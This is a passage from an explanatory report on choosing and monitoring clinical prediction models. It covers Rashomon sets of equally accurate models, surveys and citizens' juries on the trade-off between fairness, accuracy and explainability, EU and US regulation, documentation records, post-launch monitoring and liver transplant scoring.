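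The choice is still wide among the kinds of model people use in practice. *Fairness and Sparsity Within Rashomon Sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) studied scoring systems and decision diagrams, which are similar to trees. It used a solver to search directly for the models most and least favourable to a protected group, without listing them all first. Models within less than 1% of the best training accuracy ranged from highly favourable to significantly unfavourable. Requiring simpler models narrowed the range and sometimes hurt certain subgroups more than others, which fits the earlier point that a score card can be unfair because of what it leaves out.

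### Letting clinicians choose

*FAIM* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shows doctors a set of models with nearly equal performance and lets them pick one. The models are logistic regressions, which can't all be listed because each weight can take any value. The program therefore alters the best model's weights at random many times and keeps the versions that perform almost as well. It repeats this with and without race and sex as inputs, then ranks the resulting models by fairness. Doctors can use a chart to see how any model handles race and sex.

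The researchers used the tool to predict which emergency patients would be admitted to hospital, with records from Boston and about 1.8 million visits in Singapore. The table shows the largest gap in sensitivity between groups defined by race and sex together:

| Method | Boston, gap | Boston, AUROC | Singapore, gap | Singapore, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 31.6 points | 0.790 | 29.9 points | 0.804 |
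| Same, without race and sex | 15.9 points | 0.787 | 25.2 points | 0.803 |
| FAIM | 13.4 points | 0.786 | 23.4 points | 0.802 |
| Reweighing | 20.6 points | 0.789 | 24.4 points | 0.803 |
| Reductions (training under a fairness constraint) | 3.7 points | 0.706 | 3.5 points | 0.664 |

FAIM more than halved the gap in Boston while lowering AUROC by 0.004. Most of that reduction came from leaving out race and sex, and the search cut the gap by another 2.5 points. In Singapore the total improvement was smaller, and a gap of 23 points is still very large.

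Liu and colleagues say that the reductions method achieved fairness by sacrificing performance, but comparing it by AUROC puts it at a disadvantage. The method gives only yes-or-no answers, for which AUROC is just the average of sensitivity and specificity. By that average, FAIM scores 71.8% in Boston and reductions 70.6%, so reductions removed most of the remaining fairness gap while losing about one percentage point. The loss was much larger in Singapore, where FAIM scored 73% and reductions 66%. In Boston, reductions also lowered sensitivity to 65.7%, from 71.5% with ordinary logistic regression, which may be a sign of levelling down.

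The fairness ranking is flawed too, because in effect it often counts the gap in sensitivity twice. Two of its three measures, equal opportunity and equalized odds, gave the same number for most of the methods tested.

The study also provides little evidence about what doctors would do with the tool, because the researchers kept the top-ranked model in both places, though they gave clinical reasons for doing so. In Singapore, they excluded race because all of the ten fairest models left it out and none of the hundred least fair did. They kept sex in the model because it made little difference to fairness and because nobody had found sex bias in the country's hospital admissions. In Boston, the chosen model gave less weight to patients' pain scores, which may reflect differences in how men and women report pain. A doctor is well placed to judge whether such a change makes sense.

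These models predict whether doctors admitted a patient, not whether the patient needed admission, so choosing among them could not fix this problem with the target. The care management algorithm similarly predicted spending instead of illness.

### Spare models and leaked records

A set of good models can also help after deployment. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) begins with the weakness of a single small model. If the first rule in a list rates anyone with no prior arrests as low-risk, someone who can hide an arrest record will get a low rating whatever the other rules are. The paper proves that when each rule checks a single fact, changing one fact per person can be enough to do serious damage.

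If the hospital has other good models, it can switch to one of them when it discovers an attack. The replacement has to be different enough. For yes-or-no predictions:

|error of the new model − error of the old model| ≤ share of attacked records on which they disagree

If an attack makes the old model wrong on 60% of records, a replacement that disagrees with it on only 10% of the records is still wrong on at least 50%. In tests on small decision trees, the trees whose predictions differed most from those of the best tree performed best against attacks aimed at it. An attacker who learns about the switch can design a new attack, although the researchers found it difficult to fool several different trees at once.

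The same variety makes it riskier to publish the models. A small tree reveals little about the people in its training data, and the amount it can reveal grows roughly in proportion to its number of endpoints. But each additional tree gives different information about the same people. The researchers trained sets of trees on 100 records and gave up to 200 of the trees to a program that tries to reconstruct the data. The program reconstructed the data better when it had more trees and when the trees differed more.

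On average, each one-point improvement in reconstruction came with about two points of extra robustness on the COMPAS data and one on the FICO credit data. The trade-off looks better on COMPAS, but its records also became easy to reconstruct sooner, so the researchers recommend strict limits on how many trees to disclose. A hospital's training set would have far more than 100 patients and would probably be harder to reconstruct. Still, the researchers' advice to keep a varied set of models in-house and publish only a few is sensible and has little downside.

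A stored set also stays useful if the data changes slightly. When the researchers altered 6% of the records and widened the tolerance to match, more than 80% of the models were still in the set. They also prove that a model within 2 points of the best stays within 4 points of the best after a small enough change in the mix of patients. With everything else the same, a shift in the share of women from 50% to 51% is the largest the proof allows. The guarantee also assumes that the same facts still predict the same outcomes, and it does not show whether the best model itself has become worse, so it cannot replace testing at a new hospital.

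### When nobody can list the models

Most of this evidence comes from small models and small tabular datasets. Nobody can list all the good versions of a large neural network, so researchers sample them instead. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026) proposes a sampling method for any type of model, and *RashomonGB* (Hsu, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) explores gradient boosting models that perform almost equally well.

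A sample of equally good models can miss much of the variety among them. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compared sampling with complete lists of small trees on three datasets, and sampling found fewer people with conflicting predictions on all three. One complete list had over 2 million trees, and for about 52% of people at least one tree disagreed with the others. The choice between two equally good models can therefore determine what happens to a particular patient. The 52% doesn't mean that half of all decisions are arbitrary, because one dissenting tree is enough to count a person and the figure can only rise as a list gets longer.

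Searching among good models may also fail to produce fairer decisions when places are scarce. Suppose ten people compete for five places, six of them qualify, and four of the places go to people who qualify. There are 15 ways to pick those four and four ways to fill the last place, so 60 different selections are equally good. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found in a healthcare case that a sample of good models may not reflect the range of equally good selections. One reason is that the models may all rate the same qualified people as poor candidates, perhaps because the data describes them badly, in which case better data would help them more than a longer search.

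Methods for listing trees are also limited in medicine because, as Babbar and colleagues point out, earlier methods for trees and rule lists ignore predicted probabilities. Two trees with the same number of errors can give very different risk estimates, and only one may be well calibrated. A hospital that needs risk estimates should check calibration for every tree on its shortlist.

The most common mistake is to choose a model and judge it on the same patients. Suppose 100 models all have a true fairness gap of 10 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the model that looks fairest will usually appear to have a gap of less than 2 points, even though it is no fairer than the rest. Models in a Rashomon set often make the same predictions, so their errors are not independent and the understatement is smaller, but these sets can also contain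 millions of models, which makes it larger.

Liu and colleagues used 70% of their records to build the models, 10% to choose one and the remaining 20% to measure its performance. Their test patients still came from the same hospitals and years as the rest. A hospital should run its final test only on the model it has chosen, using records that nobody used in the search, preferably from later patients or another site. If that model fails and the analysts choose another, they need fresh records to test it.

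## Deciding whose priorities set the balance

A search for models can leave a hospital with several good ones and no technical reason to prefer one. On the Pareto frontier, switching models always improves one property and worsens another, so choosing one means deciding whose gain matters more. A developer who accepts a toolkit's default threshold makes such a choice, perhaps without noticing, about how many false alarms to accept for each missed case avoided. Sanderson and colleagues warn that developers may settle such conflicts haphazardly, by letting one principle dominate.

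Developers understand the models best but are rarely harmed by their errors. They may also be unusually comfortable with AI. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 80% of patients who called themselves AI experts felt positive about hospitals using AI in diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who said they knew nothing about AI. Clinicians know what a missed case does to a patient, but they must consider their own workload and liability. The institution is accountable for the result and pays for the software. Legislators can make rules for every hospital but can't set a threshold for each model. The best reason to ask patients about their priorities is that they bear the harm from errors.

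### Fairness against accuracy, privacy and security

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the US about automated decisions on prison sentences, hiring, mortgages and health insurance (*People can change, and patterns can be broken*, 2026). Each person saw one scenario and one of two sets of questions, so each result comes from only about 97 people, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

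The questions offered four options between two extremes. In the hiring scenario, for example, an AI could strongly favour brunettes and otherwise give correct results, or not favour brunettes but give highly incorrect results. The table shows what share of people chose one of the two options nearer to the stated priority:

| Scenario | Accuracy over fairness | Fairness over privacy | Fairness over security |
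|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | 80% | 63% | 40% |
| Hiring | 68% | 76% | 51% |
| Mortgage | 75% | 40% | 33% |
| Insurance | 78% | 46% | 45% |

"Privacy" here means that the company can't find out something sensitive about an applicant from the AI's training data. In the hiring scenario, the sensitive information was a criminal record, which many participants thought an employer should know about anyway. In the insurance scenario, it was depression. "Security" means that employees can't manipulate the AI to disadvantage people with blue eyes. Only the answers about privacy differed significantly between scenarios, so the differences on security could be due to chance.

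The wording probably made bias look less harmful than it is. The researchers chose "favors" to reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer, and hair colour to avoid existing stereotypes. Some participants said that favouring one group was better than marginalizing one, although the two are the same when places are limited. Suppose 20 brunettes and 80 equally qualified others apply for ten jobs. With fair treatment, each would have about a 10% chance. If an AI gives six of the jobs to brunettes, everyone else's chance falls to 5%. Bosri and colleagues acknowledge that favouritism and discrimination have much the same consequences.

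The choices were also extreme. Complete fairness came with "highly incorrect" results, whereas Rodolfa and colleagues found that fairer thresholds lowered positive predictive value by at most one percentage point. Someone who rejects a fair model that is usually wrong might still accept a one-point loss. Participants often described wrong results as unfair in themselves, so choosing accuracy didn't always mean caring less about fairness.

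The researchers removed the "no preference" option after a pilot and gave people no way to reject the AI altogether, which many might have done. In the hiring scenario, 76% found it acceptable for an employee to assess applicants, but only 44% for an AI to do so. The cases were hypothetical, and people might answer differently if their own sentence or mortgage were at stake.

### Accuracy against explanation

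A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses, discuss a policy question for several days and then vote. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two five-day juries in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members chosen to resemble the population of England. The jurors compared three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions, B matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and C beat the expert but explained nothing. The votes were:

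| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, most jurors thought a correct decision mattered more than the reasons for it. One said of the kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the other two cases, they wanted explanations so that applicants and offenders could improve their prospects and people could find biases in the data.

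Some of the difference may come from the witnesses. A kidney patient and a stroke support worker spoke about the medical cases, while recruiters and criminal justice experts spoke about the others. No rejected applicant or defendant gave evidence. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose System B, while the Manchester jury split evenly between all three systems.

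The jurors voted on a trade-off that may not exist at a particular hospital. The organizers chose the accuracy levels to make the options clear, and van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that simple models sometimes match complex ones. The votes therefore don't justify skipping a test of a readable model. The case of the pneumonia patients with asthma showed that a hospital also can't take a model's accuracy as given, as the jurors could with System C.

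*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. When asked only how important explanations were, representative samples in both countries gave an average rating of 3.7 out of 5. Ratings were higher when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, and stayed high whether a model was right 60% or 90% of the time.

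The answers changed when people had to trade accuracy against explainability. In two of the studies, with 112 and 1,344 participants, people moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned modestly towards accuracy, and slightly more so when stakes were high. The published statistics imply that the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so a large minority probably favoured explainability. The instructions also defined accuracy as making fewer "mistakes", a wording that Nussberger and colleagues say may have made accuracy more attractive.

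### Newer studies of patients and clinicians

Later studies mostly agree that people put performance first, but they also show how much people want a human involved. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of hypothetical visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash. An AI better than a specialist raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 32.5 percentage points, compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner. An AI as good as a general practitioner raised it by 19.1 points, about the same as having a clinician present (18.4). US Food and Drug Administration approval added 11.1 points, and certification by the local hospital added 7.8.

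Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies of this kind, which covered patients, clinicians and the general public. Effectiveness was the most important feature for 17 of the 30 uses of AI in those studies. Ease of use mattered more when the AI supported someone's decision than when it performed a clinical task such as screening.

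Other surveys rank explanation higher. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a survey in which dermatology patients gave explainability 26.6% of the total weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey of 596 people in Singapore, responsibility for a decision got 31.5% and explainability 27.7%.

These percentages depend on the options the researchers offered. The weight of a feature is usually the difference in value between its best and worst options, divided by the total of those differences for all features. Suppose a patient values each percentage point of accuracy at 1 and a full explanation at 10. If the survey compares models with 90% and 95% accuracy, accuracy gets 5 of 15, or 33%. If it compares models with 70% and 95% accuracy, the same patient's values give accuracy 25 of 35, or 71%. A hospital should therefore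 ask about the differences between its own candidate models instead of borrowing weights from a published survey.

### Should the public's preference decide?

The best argument for following patients' preferences is that professionals can misjudge them. In a survey cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, although they weren't asked what they would give up for it. The jurors, who had to choose, mostly gave up explanations in medical cases. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a universal right to an explanation might go against citizens' wishes and interests. People affected by a decision also notice things that experts may overlook, such as a rejected applicant's need to know what to improve.

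The main argument against is that a majority may accept harm to a minority. One participant in the study by Bosri and colleagues defended the biased but accurate option because it was at least correct for "everyone else". A vote can even produce more errors overall. Suppose a disease affects 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and two models miss these shares of cases:

| | Group A | Group B | Total missed |
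|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% (90 people) | 40% (40 people) | 130 |
| Model 2 | 12% (108 people) | 15% (15 people) | 123 |

If everyone with the disease voted for the model that was better for their own group, Model 1 would win by 900 votes to 100, although it misses seven more people.

People may also not recognize a risk to others when a survey describes it. Bracic and colleagues found that an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients was no less popular than one with no information about its training data. Some respondents may have assumed the AI with no information was just as bad. Others may misunderstand how AI works. One participant in Bosri and colleagues' study thought an AI could not be racist and would treat everyone equally.

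A jury has time to hear evidence, question witnesses and correct mistaken beliefs, which a 15-minute online survey does not allow. But even a well-informed majority can vote for its own interests, so some protections shouldn't depend on the vote. In the example, a rule that no model may miss more than 25% of cases in any group would exclude Model 1 before anyone voted. The law already sets some minimums, and a hospital can add others.

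This combination protects people who would lose a vote and makes the hospital defend its limit openly, but it still involves value judgments, since someone has to choose the 25%. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a jury of 18 that mirrors the population has only about two members from that group, so a hospital should recruit more people from the groups that a model serves worst.

### Two proposed procedures

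Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, propose that people look at the available compromises before anyone fixes a fairness limit:

1. Analysts put a value on each outcome, such as a repaid loan or a wrongly refused one, both for the institution and for the person affected.
2. They choose a way to compare groups. An egalitarian measure looks for the smallest difference in average benefit, and a Rawlsian one, after the philosopher John Rawls, for the highest benefit to the worst-off group.
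3. They test many decision rules and keep those on the frontier.
4. The institution, the people affected and any regulator choose one together.

The second step can reverse the result. Suppose one rule gives two groups average benefits of 9 and 5, and another gives both groups 4. The second rule scores better on the egalitarian measure, although it leaves both groups worse off, while the first scores better on the Rawlsian measure. In a German lending dataset, rules with separate settings for each group could do well on the Rawlsian measure while keeping about 98% of the lender's maximum benefit. Reducing the egalitarian gap to zero left the lender with less than 75% of that maximum. A lender that committed to a zero gap before seeing these figures might regret it.

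Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets and three real ones, including one of intensive care patients with sepsis. Rules that made some decisions partly at random often offered better compromises on the egalitarian measure. But the researchers chose the values themselves and reported no trial with real stakeholders. The frontier may also look different on new patients. When the researchers used one rule for everyone in the sepsis data and the egalitarian measure, the frontier covered 97% of the range between the worst and best results on the training data, but only 16% on the test data. Part of that drop may come from how they scaled the measure, but a hospital should still show its panel results from patients not used to build the frontier.

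*FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) starts from people's stated requirements. Someone chooses a type of fairness, a privacy level and a minimum accuracy in ordinary words, and the system turns these choices into numbers. A "strict" fairness limit, for example, means a gap of at most 3 percentage points, and a "moderate" one at most 5. The system then discards models that break the limits, picks the most accurate of the rest, and records the reasons.

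The chosen models met all the limits on three of the five public datasets tested. On student records, the fairness gap was 6 points, above the limit of 5, and on diabetes data the model missed the limits for both fairness and accuracy. The paper also gives conflicting accuracy figures for census data, with 82% for the chosen model in one place and 51% for a fair and private model in another, and doesn't explain the difference.

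The researchers also tested the translation between words and numbers. The system converted 86% of requests correctly, and participants picked the right plain-language description of a setting 91% of the time, though the researchers don't report the number of participants. A common mistake was confusing equal opportunity with equalized odds. A hospital could avoid these terms by asking how many missed cases and false alarms people would accept in each group.

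### A worked choice

An invented hospital wants a model that warns of sudden deterioration. It sets its minimum standards before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favourite. Patient representatives and doctors agree that the model must catch at least 65% of cases in each group. Nurses say they can handle up to eight false alarms for each case caught. The hospital also requires the model to catch 70% of cases at a second hospital, as a test of robustness. It then tests five models on records with 800 cases in group A and 200 in group B:

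| Model | Caught in A | Caught in B | False alarms per case caught | Caught at second hospital | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 91% | 56% | 4 | 80% | No |
| Q | 84% | 76% | 5 | 77% | No |
| R | 80% | 75% | 5 | 76% | Yes |
| S | 88% | 82% | 11 | 79% | No |
| T | 86% | 80% | 4 | 61% | No |

P misses too many cases in group B, S raises too many false alarms, and T does badly at the second hospital, which leaves only Q and R.

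Model Q catches 824 of the 1,000 cases and model R catches 790, but staff can follow how R reaches each result. The hospital asks separate panels of patients and clinicians how many extra missed cases per 1,000 they would accept in return for a model that staff can follow. Half of each panel is told that Q catches 34 more patients, and the other half that R misses 34 more. If the two halves give very different answers, the wording is influencing them and the panel needs more discussion. Members can also reject both models.

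Suppose the typical answer is 10 among patients and 20 among clinicians. Both are below 34, so the hospital chooses Q. If the clinicians' answer were 50, the panels would disagree, and the hospital's board would have to decide and publish its reasons. It could also show staff the results of both models, as van der Veer and colleagues suggest, if a test with those staff shows that a second opinion helps.

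## Approving, documenting and monitoring the deployed model

Before a hospital deploys a model, it has to satisfy the law and record why it chose that model. Afterwards, someone has to keep checking that those reasons still hold. None of the main EU and US rules sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum fairness gap, so the people who build and use the model have to decide most of the trade-offs themselves.

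| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Properties covered | If two properties conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 | All four | The developer must find an appropriate balance and document it |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of medical devices | In force, but many prediction tools fall outside it | Mainly accuracy and robustness | The agency weighs benefits against risks |
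| US disclosure rule for tools in health records | In force until December 28 | Accuracy, fairness and robustness, through disclosure only | No provision |
| US rule against discrimination in healthcare | In force | Fairness | No provision |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices, and to AI for certain sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, emergency triage and predicting whether someone will reoffend.

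Developers will have to examine their data for bias, make the system clear enough for users to interpret its output, and design it so that a person can override it. They will also have to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, including against deliberate manipulation, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

The Act deals with trade-offs more directly than any of the US rules. Developers must consider how the requirements affect one another and describe in their technical documentation any trade-offs they made to comply. A regulator could therefore ask why a developer accepted lower sensitivity in one group, but would have no legal threshold to judge the answer against.

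European technical standards may eventually provide more detail, and a developer who follows one can presume that the system meets the corresponding duty. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards as one reason for postponing the duties. The duties for sensitive uses now start 16 months later than planned, on December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products start a year later than planned, on August 2, 2028.

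The duties for medical devices could change again before then. The same regulation lets the European Commission limit duties under the Act where product law already gives equal protection. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the Act's list of product laws, as part of a plan to simplify the rules for medical devices.

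The 2026 amendment to the Act should make fairness checks easier. To measure a fairness gap, a hospital may need data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. The Act already gave developers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect bias. The amendment extends that basis to organizations that use the systems, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

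### US rules

A US law from 2016 exempts some decision support software from FDA review. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. Interpretability can therefore determine whether the agency reviews a model. For example, a readable score card based on lab results might be exempt. The FDA sets no general minimum AUROC or maximum gap between groups for the devices it does review.

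The rule against discrimination comes from the civil rights section of the Affordable Care Act. Since May 2025, healthcare providers that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital doing this would find the old kidney formula, which included race, but would have no particular reason to look for racial bias in the care management algorithm, which didn't. The rule's general ban on discrimination covers both, but the hospital would have to find the algorithm's bias before it could correct it.

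The disclosure rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on, its known risks and how well it performs. The rule also required developers to manage the tool's risks.

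ONC is now withdrawing both requirements. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule removed only 14 but still dropped the disclosures.

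ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms belonged to the FDA and the discrimination rule. Clinicians probably did rarely open them, but as some public commenters pointed out, the disclosures mattered most to the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. The argument about safety is weaker, because many of these tools fall outside FDA review and the discrimination rule doesn't make vendors disclose anything. Nonalgorithmic sensibly advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts, and again with every update.

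### What the documents should record

A good record lets someone who took no part in the decision see what the hospital gave up and why. Koshiyama and colleagues suggest that designers state in advance what an algorithm is supposed to do, so that others can judge whether it does it. A hospital should do the same with its limits. For the invented hospital that chose model Q to warn of sudden deterioration, the record might look like this:

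| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Models rejected | P caught only 56% of cases in group B; S raised 11 false alarms per case; T caught only 61% at the second hospital; R missed 34 more cases per 1,000 than Q |
| Measured costs | Staff can't read Q as they could R; Q misses 44 more cases per 1,000 than S, but raises about 5,400 fewer false alarms |
| Limits, and who chose them | At least 65% of cases caught in each group (patient representatives and doctors); at most eight false alarms per case (nurses); at least 70% caught at a second hospital (the hospital) |
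| Final choice | The panels' answers, the name of the person who approved Q, and the date |
| Reasons to reopen the choice | An alarm from monitoring, a new version of the model, or a change in who receives the alerts |

The rejected models are worth recording because the reasons for rejecting them can stop applying. If the hospital hires more nurses, for example, it may be able to handle model S's false alarms.

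Published reporting standards cover only part of the work of approving, documenting and monitoring a model. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for studies of prediction models. Researchers using it should report performance with confidence intervals, including for important groups of patients, and describe anything they did about fairness. FUTURE-AI is an international guideline based on six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. It recommends logging and regular audits after launch. A model card is a short document in which a developer states a model's intended use, limits and results for different groups.

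None of the three specifies how large a gap is acceptable. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that reporting standards specify what a study must contain, but not what result a model must achieve before a hospital uses it. A developer could follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly while reporting that a model misses half the cases in one group. A model card describes the model the developer chose, so it usually can't show whether a rejected model would have suited a hospital's patients better.

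### What to track after launch

Some faults show up within hours and others only after months, so the hospital needs several kinds of measurement:

| When the hospital knows | What to track, for each group | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | Missing inputs, the spread of scores, the share of patients flagged | A broken data feed, new codes, a change in patients |
| Within days | How quickly staff respond, how often they overrule the model | Ignored alerts, loss of trust |
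| Once outcomes are complete | Sensitivity, false positive rate, calibration, AUROC | Worse predictions, a new fairness gap |
| Every year and after each update | The original tests for robustness and planted faults | New weaknesses, reviewers who can no longer spot errors |

The daily checks are easy to run and don't require data on patient outcomes. They would catch an input that disappears. For example, a 2024 US health survey used by Bellibatlu and colleagues had dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol. A change in the share of patients flagged doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a bad flu season could also cause it.

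Records of how often staff overrule a model are useful for monitoring it. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests the AI had not approved. This rate should be watched closely because the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denied requests, but it does not capture errors that the clinicians also made.

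### Why a good model can look bad

Outcomes recorded after launch depend on how staff respond to the alerts. The intensive care model from the first section flagged 160 of 1,000 patients and caught 70 of the 100 who needed intensive care. If the alerts now lead to early treatment that keeps 35 of those 70 out of intensive care, the records will contain 35 correct alerts and 125 false ones. The positive predictive value will appear to fall from 44% to 22%, and sensitivity from 70% to 54%, although the model is working as well as before and is helping patients.

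The same effect can create a false fairness gap. Suppose a model catches 70 of 100 cases in each of two groups, but staff respond faster to alerts about group A. Treatment prevents the outcome in 40 of the 70 patients in group A and in only 10 of the 70 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, outcome prevented | 40 | 10 |
| Caught, outcome recorded | 30 | 60 |
| Missed, outcome recorded | 30 | 30 |
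| Apparent sensitivity | 50% | 67% |

The model appears to serve group A worse in these records, although group A is actually getting better care. A hospital that lowered the threshold for group A would be addressing the wrong problem. Retraining on these records is also risky, because the new model would learn that patients helped by the earlier model were at low risk, much as the pneumonia models learned that patients with asthma were at low risk.

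A bad model can also look good if doctors diagnose a disease only when they test for it and mostly test the patients the model flags. Suppose a model flags 70 of 100 true cases and doctors confirm all of them, but they diagnose only 15 of the other 30. The model's apparent sensitivity is 70 out of 85, or 82%, while its true sensitivity is 70%.

Outcomes that take years to appear cause a different error. Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers default within two years, half of them in the first year. If the bank checks a perfectly calibrated model's two-year predictions after one year, the model will seem to overestimate the risk twofold. The bank should therefore judge the model only on loans that are at least two years old, so it learns about new problems late. It also never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

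To reduce these distortions, a hospital can record what treatment each patient received between the alert and the outcome, and test a random sample of unflagged patients thoroughly. It can also introduce the model one ward at a time and use the remaining wards as a comparison. Withholding alerts for a random share of patients would give the clearest answer, but few hospitals would do that when a missed case could be fatal.

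### How many cases an alarm needs

Suppose a model missed 20% of cases in a group before launch, and the hospital wants to know if this rises to 30%. It waits for 120 new cases in that group and raises an alarm if the model missed 32 or more of them. If the miss rate is still 20%, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. If it has risen to 30%, the chance of an alarm is about 81%.

With ten cases a month in this group, that takes a year, and the higher miss rate would mean about 12 extra missed patients in that time. With two cases a month, it would take five years, and the hospital would probably have replaced the model by then.

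The hospital can get an earlier warning by accepting more false alarms. With 50 cases and an alarm at 13 misses, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%, and the chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate to 30% is about 78%. This is a good trade-off if an alarm only means that a doctor reviews the missed cases, but a poor one if it means switching the model off.

Monitoring many groups makes false alarms more common, as does running many tests before launch. With eight independent groups, the hospital would need about 190 cases per group, instead of roughly 110 to 120, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5% in each round of checks while maintaining the same power to detect a rise to 30%. Checking the running total every month also adds false alarms unless the hospital uses a stricter limit at each check. For very small groups, having a doctor review every missed case is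 better than waiting for a statistical alarm.

### When to retune, replace or withdraw

When an alarm goes off, the hospital should first check the data for faults, because a broken lab feed can look like a failing model. If the data is sound, the hospital can use the AUROC to choose between retuning and retraining, as it would at a new site. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUROC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries at new sites. Refitting the model to local data raised its AUROC to 0.75. Whether 0.75 is good enough depends on the minimum the hospital set at the start.

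Retuning changes the agreed balance, so the people who set the original limits should see the new figures. Regulators have a similar concern about updates. The FDA can approve a plan for later changes along with the original device, so a developer doesn't need a new review each time it retrains the model within the plan's limits.

A hospital should replace a model if retraining can't bring it back above the minimum, or if another model is now better on every property. It should switch a model off at once if an essential input has failed or if the model is leading staff to give harmful treatment. Someone on every shift should have the authority to do this. Koshiyama and colleagues also list "circuit-breaking", a mechanism that stops a system automatically.

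Keeping a model with a fairness gap is sometimes safer than withdrawing it. Suppose a model's sensitivity in one group falls from 70% to 60%, below the hospital's limit of 65%. If doctors without the model would notice only 40% of that group's cases in time, switching it off would make the group worse off. The hospital could keep the model running, order extra checks for that group, and set a deadline for replacing it with a better model. But if doctors would catch 60% without the model, it only adds false alarms for that group.

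### Liver scores in the UK and the US

Since 2018 the UK has used a Transplant Benefit Score to rank adults waiting for many of its donated livers. The score is how long a patient is expected to live over the next five years with a transplant, minus how long they are expected to live in that period without one. Doctors and patients have criticized it for giving younger adults too little priority.

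An invented example shows how the five-year limit can have that effect:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with transplant | 4.6 years | 4.1 years |
| Next five years, without | 2.4 years | 1.1 years |
| Benefit within five years | 2.2 years | 3.0 years |
| Whole life, with transplant | 30 years | 12 years |
| Whole life, without | 3 years | 1.2 years |
| Benefit over whole life | 27 years | 10.8 years |

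The older patient ranks first under the five-year rule and second if the score counts every year of life. Both forecasts could be perfectly accurate, so a more accurate model would not settle which patient should come first. Counting every year would have its own problems, because it would nearly always favour the young and would require forecasts over decades, based on patients who had transplants when treatment was different.

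The US has already revised its own liver score, MELD, which uses creatinine and other measurements to estimate a patient's risk of dying within three months. Women usually have less muscle than men and therefore produce less creatinine, so a woman with the same kidney damage as a man got a lower score and lower priority for a transplant. In July 2023 the US transplant network adopted a new version, which adds 1.33 points for women, includes another blood test and limits how much very high creatinine can raise the score.

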